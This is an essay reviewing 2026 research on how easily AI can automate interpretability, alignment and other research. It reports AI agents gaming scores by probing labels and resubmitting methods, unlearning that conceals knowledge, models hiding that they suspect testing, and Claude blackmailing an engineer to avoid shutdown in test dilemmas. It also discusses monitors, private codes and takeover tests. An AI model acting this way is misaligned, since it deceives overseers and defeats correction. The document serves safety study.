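An agent can do well at finding planted flaws without understanding much. If the developer always chooses from twenty kinds of flaw, a blind guess is right 5% of the time, and an agent that has practised on thousands of cases will learn which flaws developers tend to plant. Planting a flaw also leaves traces. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original. This method wouldn't work for a flaw that arose during pretraining, because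 there would be no clean original to compare with.

Another substitute is to test whether an explanation predicts what happens when a researcher changes part of the network. The explanation in Anthropic's experiment passed this test when accuracy recovered, but a wrong explanation can make the same prediction. If the feature actually responded to any statement about the user's plans, harmful or not, suppressing it would still have restored accuracy. The researchers tested several rival explanations, but a program that scores explanations can only rule out the rivals that somebody has thought of.

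Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, warns that a system trained to make accurate predictions may give explanations that sound right but don't help experts catch mistakes. He proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts do this. In his example, an explanation shows that a medical model suggested iron deficiency because the condition is common in the patient's age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group where that assumption fails, and can correct the model.

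This is a better test of an explanation, but it is far less grindable. If an expert needs ten minutes per explanation and charges $150 an hour, each score costs $25, so $200,000 buys only 8,000 scores.

The remaining substitute is usefulness on a later task, and two leading interpretability teams have moved towards it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring its progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less.

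Practical scores can mislead too. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and the obvious way to score them is to check whether the model fails a test of that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity material by this measure. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who used the test score as a reward would therefore reinforce concealment as much as removal.

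### Turning usefulness into a reward

Despite these weaknesses, a developer could use the substitutes to train a model to invent interpretability methods. A possible scheme has four steps:

1. A research model writes a program that examines a target network once and saves a description of it.
2. A second model answers questions about the target network without the description.
3. The second model answers them again with the description.
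4. The research model earns a reward if the description made the answers more accurate or reduced the computing they required.

The questions in steps 2 and 3 have to be new to the research model, so that it can't tailor the description to them. They should also be hard to answer just by watching how the network behaves. One such question is which of 1,000 training examples would improve the network most. The developer can find out by training a separate copy of the network on each example. At $1 per copy, the answer costs $1,000, or one cent per attempt if it is reused to score 100,000 attempts.

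If a₀ and a₁ are the accuracy without and with the description, and c₀ and c₁ are the computing used, the reward for one task could be

$$R = (a_1 - a_0) + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{c_1}{c_0}\right)$$

where λ sets how much saved computing is worth. The table uses invented figures and a λ of 0.5.

| Question about the network | Accuracy without → with | Computing without → with | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
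| Which training examples would help it most? | 60% → 66% | 100 → 40 | 0.36 |
| At which word does it become sure of its answer? | 70% → 70% | 100 → 110 | −0.05 |

The description helped with the first question, but on the second, reading it took more compute than it saved. The average reward is 0.155.

A high reward would not guarantee a good explanation. The saved description might be a set of unrelated shortcuts that answer most of the questions but don't help a person understand the network. It might also miss anything the questions don't test. If all the questions are about short texts, a description can score well and still leave out the part of the network that pursues a goal over weeks.

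In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to do interpretability with a simpler reward. They trained one copy of the model they wanted to study to describe an activation in words, and another copy to rebuild the activation from those words alone. They used reinforcement learning to reward the pair for matching the original activation closely.

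Learning to describe a model's activations in words is about as easy to practise as mathematics with an answer key. Every piece of text supplies new activations, the correct answer is the original activation, and no person has to judge the result. The descriptions became more informative over training in all three Claude models studied. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Agents using the method also beat the alternatives at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

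The reward does not require the descriptions to be true. The two copies could develop a private code in which "the user is a nurse" stands for something unrelated to nurses, and the rebuilt activation would be just as accurate. This is less likely at the start because both copies can already use English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their audit findings with independent methods. Those slower checks are the main reason to trust the findings, because a private code could earn the same training score as true descriptions.

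### Learning from a weaker teacher

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, generally has the same difficulty. But some of its problems can be scored, and Anthropic has tested how well AI agents do on them without human researchers.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model acts as the teacher and labels examples, often wrongly. A larger model, the student, has to learn the task from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

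$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Here "student" and "teacher" stand for the student's and teacher's accuracies, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the bad labels did not lower its accuracy. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean a student accuracy of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

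The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112 hours, so the agents worked roughly seven times as long.

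Each agent worked separately but could read the others' findings and code. They did much better when each started from a different broad direction. Otherwise, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own answers. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of research steps, because they could no longer test an idea quickly before committing to a full experiment.

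The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the authors had predicted:

- In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right.
- In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be correct. They also simply ran the code to see whether it worked.
- They tried many random starting points for training, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
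- They changed one submitted answer at a time and watched whether the score rose or fell, which revealed the correct label.

The third trick works because scores are noisy. The highest score among 100 equally good attempts will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above their average. Capping submissions stopped the tricks only at an extreme limit of around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

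The agents could check their score on the test examples as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is. Tests on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on maths and coding, while another worked on maths but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they did a poor job of extracting the larger model's own preferences, which the method relies on.

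The study is only indirect evidence for the grindability hypothesis, since nobody trained the agents on this problem. The agents used the score while they worked, much as Greenblatt describes models using tests when writing software. Training on whole projects of this kind would be expensive. Each agent's share of the cost was about $2,000, so the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning would buy about 1,300 attempts, or 81 groups of sixteen.

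### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one kind of bad behaviour at a time, for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. The agent never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method.

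The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program measured what fraction of the gap the method had closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

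| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
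| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The researchers checked whether these gains carried over to other settings. On a benchmark that the agents had never optimized for, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The gains also held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

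How varied the benchmarks were mattered a great deal. When agents optimized only one, the result did not generalize.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, together covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Even experts find it hard to guess what will work without trying it, so quick scoring gives a large advantage. Starting the agents from the human ideas made no difference to their results.

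Five agents working for 48 hours on 150 methods spend 1.6 agent-hours on each. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues give for running an agent, and an assumed $4 an hour for the chip, each attempt costs a little over $8, or perhaps $10 with scoring. For $200,000, a lab could make about 20,000 attempts, which 45 parallel slots could finish in 30 days. By number of attempts, this kind of research is 250 times less grindable than the maths problem but 100 times more grindable than the one-week cell assay.

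The agents cheated less visibly than in April. A monitoring system confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. The researchers excluded these cases but caution that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

A smaller experiment came closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This time the agent was optimizing the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

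The blog version of the study has a more precise title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). All ten failures already had public benchmarks. Anthropic draws the same distinction in its announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), noting that common failures are measurable while the success of alignment research as a whole is extremely hard to measure.

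### When a better score does not carry over

A model can also improve on a test of its behaviour without becoming much safer elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why* when they tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it sometimes, for example, blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down. They trained the model on different kinds of written examples and measured how often it still misbehaved.

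| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

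The last two rows are equally good on this test, but training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to give advice, are much less like the test, yet they produced the best overall result on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because the model can stop failing the test while most of the problem remains.

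Similarly, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such dilemmas, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from the training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

These results are compatible with the August study. Its agents had to improve on several different benchmarks at once, and their methods failed to generalize when they had only one. Its audits also looked for the same failure that the agents had been trying to fix, whereas Kutasov and colleagues looked for misbehaviour more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues show that alignment training can generalize widely if it teaches the reasons for good behaviour. In their experiments, gains from documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning, which the August study did not test.

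Still, this kind of success may be hard to achieve reliably. Lindsey, who works at the company that ran all these experiments, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The company had published the encouraging results on teaching reasons seven months earlier.

### Where the resemblance to mathematics ends

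Improving a training method against a chosen measure resembles solving a stated maths problem. An agent can try an idea, get a score and try again. Nobody has to judge whether the idea was sensible, so taste matters less. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying a wide variety of ideas may substitute for taste, since an elegant method can lose to a simple one. A reliable score also makes it harder to take weak results for good ones, a mistake models made in Greenblatt's AI safety projects.

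The resemblance is weaker in what a good score proves. If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician can read the theorem and know exactly what has been proved. A 96% improvement on reward hacking benchmarks doesn't show how the model will behave in situations they don't cover. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That supports Cindy Wu's objection that defining a good score is most of the work, and it makes this part of alignment research more like inventing a useful definition than proving a theorem.

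Some failures are also slow to observe. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks, and each task takes two days. A researcher would need to run about 3,000 tasks, or 6,000 days of running time, to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Comparing two ways of preventing it would take several times more. Copies of the model can run tasks in parallel, but each attempt still uses far more compute than a 30-minute experiment on a small model. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow alignment research as the failures get harder to observe.

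They also suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. That would make the failure easy to practise on soon after its discovery. Someone would still have to recognize the first examples as a problem without the help of a benchmark.

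## What this implies for the order in which safety-relevant capabilities arrive

If AI speeds up work on making models more capable years before it speeds up work on making them safe, developers could have very capable systems but only today's methods for controlling them. The reverse order would be much less dangerous. The grindability hypothesis offers a way to predict which kind of work speeds up first, and where cyber operations and laboratory biology fall in the sequence.

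### AI research against safety research

One published forecast is that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research (work on making models more able) tenfold, so that a year brings ten years of progress at today's pace, before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The forecaster chose five areas of each kind and rated them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers where AI should bring a speed-up sooner. The ratings combine the forecaster's judgement with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The averages below are calculated from the individual ratings.

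| Factor | Weight | Capabilities research | Safety research | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, easy feedback | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.4 | +1.18 |
| Needs labour more than computing | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.1 | −1.05 |
| Needs engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 7.1 | 4.9 | +0.38 |
| Low risk that the AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 8.6 | 1.2 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 9.1 | 4.0 | +0.30 |
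| Available data | 0.2 | 6.8 | 3.3 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | +0.01 |
| Weighted average | | 6.45 | 5.21 | +1.24 |

If safety research had feedback as good as that in capabilities research, the two averages would be almost equal. This agrees with the grindability hypothesis, but only because the forecaster weighted feedback so heavily. If the computing factor had a little more than twice its current weight, safety research would have the higher average. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

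The two groups also overlap. Testing models for dangerous capabilities rates 5.93, and AI control (getting useful work from a model that may be working against its developers) rates 5.78. Both rate higher than improvements to pretraining, at 5.37, because pretraining experiments need so much computing. Alignment theory rates lowest, at 4.04.

One critic thought the forecast relied too heavily on the sabotage factor, since future models may not try to sabotage anything. The forecaster replied, correctly, that dropping the factor doesn't change the conclusion. Without it, capabilities research still leads by 6.3 to 5.4.

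The same critic made a better objection about task length. Once models reliably do a week's work, researchers who want to improve them further have to test them on work that takes weeks, so feedback on capabilities research gets slower, while much safety research can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. Pretraining research avoids this problem because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text, and so does work on making existing models cheaper to run, which doesn't require measuring new abilities. With the weights above, capabilities research would stay ahead, at 5.9, even with the lowest possible score for task length. But the critic later suggested that the problem belongs under feedback, where it could matter much more.

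Another reader pointed out that some safety work benefits from large amounts of mediocre material. Thousands of clumsy attempts to hide a flaw in a program are useful for testing a monitoring system, while a similar number of mediocre ideas about pretraining would be of little use. The forecaster agreed, and also conceded that a general advance in AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

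### How much AI research is cheap to check

In April 2026 Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, gave a 26% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. By this he means that the leading company would slow by only about 5% if it lost all its human researchers. He gave 30% for a weaker milestone, at which the company would rather lose those researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. His median date for the weaker milestone is early 2031. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, puts a comparable milestone in early 2030.

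In early 2026, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that full automation had about a 10% chance that year and was much more likely within three to five years. Cotra saw the main gaps in research judgement and creativity.

Greenblatt's estimates aren't higher partly because so little AI research is cheap to check. A new training method may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it works, and someone needs taste to come up with the idea, set up the experiment and interpret the result. The parts he considers easy to check are narrower:

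- writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification
- building well-specified internal tools
- trying out prompts and agent set-ups against a cheap benchmark
- making some applications of AI more efficient

He is unsure about building training environments, because it is hard to verify that an environment is reasonable.

Speeding up only the easy parts has a limited effect. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

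$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast. When half the work becomes 100 times as fast, the project doesn't quite double its speed. A tenfold speed-up requires about 91% of the work to become 100 times as fast. This assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and Greenblatt thinks they might not. Much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with moderate taste could still speed things up a great deal.

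In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested the part of AI R&D that needs new ideas by asking AI agents to find a training technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing to run experiments and reached at most 15% of the published technique's gain. They could measure their results, so the harder part was probably finding a good idea, although the study tested only one technique.

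OpenAI's own figures fit the hypothesis less well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. The hypothesis would suggest a better result on the inference tasks, because the speed and correctness of inference code are usually easy to measure.

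Greenblatt's system could do straightforward pieces of safety projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He expects that AI will soon often be able to automate many weeks of well-specified safety research, and presumes the same of capabilities research that needs little computing. If so, the important gap is between well-specified research and research that needs taste. Safety and capabilities research both include some of each, though capabilities research probably has a larger share of well-specified work.

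### What the companies reported in late 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own (*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

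Both statements can be true, because AI can do a lot of useful work on a model without speeding up the whole process if something else, such as the supply of computing, limits it. Four releases in five weeks don't settle whether development has sped up, because a company can prepare several versions of one model family at once. The settings also differ, since a safety report that found a large acceleration could oblige Google to add safeguards, whereas describing rapid progress in an interview is good publicity.

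The evidence of acceleration is stronger for Anthropic, where METR had access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

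Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public measurements may not make up for the missing evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

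Doubling the pace of capabilities research is far from full automation, but it could already put safety research behind. Suppose capabilities research runs at twice its old pace and safety research at 1.2 times. After one year, models would have advanced as much as they used to in two years, but safety methods only as much as they used to in 1.2 years. In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

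### The order for five capabilities

To extend the prediction beyond AI research, we need five steps, and each can fail:

1. Count the scored attempts that a budget buys for each capability. The count misleads if the scores are poor.
2. Assume that more attempts bring faster improvement. This fails if models gain mostly from checking their own work on the job.
3. Assume that the improvement stays close to what the model practised. If practice at software makes a model a better biologist, biology arrives sooner.
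4. Assume that the counts stay roughly the same. Robots, simulators and better graders all change them.
5. Convert rates of improvement into dates. A skill that starts at a high level can arrive first even if it improves slowly.

The table uses costs from the earlier examples, with a budget of $200,000 and a period of 30 days where figures allow.

| Predicted place | Capability | Supply of scored practice | What could change its place |
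|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software and AI engineering | About 25,000 attempts in a single training step at Xiaomi | Work that needs new ideas or expensive experiments |
| 2 | Cyber offence and defence | Tens of thousands of confirmed software flaws, but only about 1,200 attempts at a large simulated network | Defenders who respond |
| 3 | Checkable safety research | About 20,000 attempts | How quickly people can write tests for new failures |
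| 4 | Safety research that needs taste | About 8,000 expert judgements | Whether experts agree |
| 5 | Hands-on biology | About 200 one-week experiments | Robots and simulators |

Cyber operations could also arrive before or after checkable safety research, because finding flaws is easier to practise than that research and taking over a whole network is harder. Ordinary software engineering should stay ahead of both, though AI research as a whole may not.

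The last two places, taste and biology, are the least certain. If an expert's verdict is wrong 30% of the time, the earlier formula for noisy scores makes 8,000 judgements equivalent to about 1,300 clean ones. At an error rate of 42%, they are equivalent to about 200, the same as the biology experiments. Those judgements were ten-minute verdicts on explanations, but finding out whether a whole research direction was worth pursuing can take years, which would put taste last. Biology could also move up, because Ginkgo's robots tested thousands of mixtures a month in one convenient reaction.

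Greenblatt also expects physical work to come later, though he doesn't rely on counts like these. One of his milestones is AI that matches people at everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including manufacturing, robotics and biotechnology. His median date for this is late 2034, more than three years after his median for AI research. He cautions that the gap between the medians overstates the typical wait, because each date has some chance of being very late.

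### Why harms may come in a different order

An AI skill that improves slowly can still be dangerous if a small amount of help adds a lot of expected damage. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack that succeeds one time in 1,000 without AI, and each success does $10 billion of damage. Help that makes success 1.4 times as likely adds $4 billion of expected damage. If the same number of people attempt an online fraud that works 1% of the time and costs the victim $10,000, help that makes success ten times as likely adds only $900,000. These figures are invented, apart from the 1.4, which is the uncertain central estimate from the trial with laboratory novices.

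Developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protection, reflect this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks as of December 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks each have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic's thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
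|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full laboratory cycle with no person involved |
| Anthropic | "CBRN-3": significantly helps people with a basic technical background | "CBRN-4": substantially helps state programmes with moderate resources |

Only OpenAI's Critical threshold mentions the model doing the physical work, as one of two ways to meet it. A model can cross all the other thresholds by advising people. Slow progress at hands-on biology would therefore delay one route to harm but have little effect on the others.

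So far, companies have applied the lower thresholds as a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice enough to meet that threshold. Getting that evidence from a trial with novices would have been slow and expensive.

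Cyber ratings can rest on more direct evidence, such as the Zero Energy results that support OpenAI's Critical rating for its two Astra models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and even during development for those rated Critical. Anthropic's policy sets a "dramatic acceleration" threshold for AI research, and Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed it.

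Defenders can use the same abilities that give a model a high cyber rating. Each flaw that a software maker finds and repairs is one fewer for attackers to use, but users remain exposed until they install the repair. If people discover 100 flaws a month and users take three months on average to install each repair, about 300 known flaws are open at any time. If AI raises discovery to 1,000 a month and cuts the delay to two weeks, about 500 are open, so exposure rises even though users install repairs much faster. Exposure should fall again once AI has found most of the flaws in existing software, provided that new code is safer.

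Practice can make a model better at finding and repairing software flaws, but this does little to help a hospital that can't restart its machines during the day to install the repairs. New vaccines face a similar but larger delay because they need trials and factories. IFP, a policy research institute in Washington, calls a field "offense-dominant" when people cannot develop or deploy defences in time to meet a new danger. By that definition, even a dangerous capability that improves slowly can make a field offense-dominant if the defences take longer to develop or deploy.

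### Trying to change the order

If safety research lags mainly because its feedback is poor, the obvious response is to improve that feedback. The forecaster suggests turning more safety problems into scored tasks, for example by building models with planted flaws or games in which one AI tries to sneak bad code past another. Anyone can start on this without waiting for governments or competitors. A useful test can serve thousands of AI researchers, as Anthropic's ten alignment failures did on a small scale.

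Another proposal is early access, in which a company could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, safety researchers would have the newest model to themselves about 40% of the time. But a company that waits a month falls behind one that doesn't. Better tools for safety research may also speed up capabilities research, since much of the engineering is the same.

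IFP would prepare for a larger shift in how AI companies use their computing and staff. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP interprets pacing as agreeing in advance on thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, incentives would move computing and staff towards safety, defences or wider use of existing AI. IFP does not argue that current automation justifies such a step, and it warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth.

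IFP also wants companies to publish more about how they train models, including how well simulated environments work for developing abilities in fields other than AI. That would help people spot fields where practice is becoming easier to provide. Learning that a company has a good simulator for laboratory work, or a network with realistic AI defenders, might give some warning before test scores rise. Companies may object that such details help their competitors, and a list of newly grindable skills could help people with bad intentions.

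The main objection to building more checkable safety tasks is that they may give false assurance. Suppose 20% of new training methods make a model safer, and a test passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. About 69% of the methods that pass are then useful. If researchers, or their AI agents, optimize against the test until 60% of the useless methods pass too, only 27% of the passing methods are useful. That is little better than the 20% expected without a test, but the company has a much longer list of successes to cite when it decides whether to release a model. This can happen, for example, when models hide dangerous knowledge instead of losing it.

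Supporters of scored safety tasks have a good answer for known failures. A model that stops leaking private information in many different settings is better than one that doesn't, even if the tests miss something. When several benchmarks counted towards the score, Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to tests the agents had never optimized for. Developers can also keep some tests back, use them rarely and replace them once they leak. Without scored tasks, safety research would have to rely on a few people's judgement while capabilities research sped up.

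That answer is weaker for a model that behaves well only while it lacks power. The natural test, as the critic of the tenfold forecast observed, would be to let the model become powerful enough to take over and see what it does, but nobody can safely run that test. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. Deciding whether a substitute resembles the real danger takes taste, so this part of checkable safety research can't move much faster than people or models can make that judgement.
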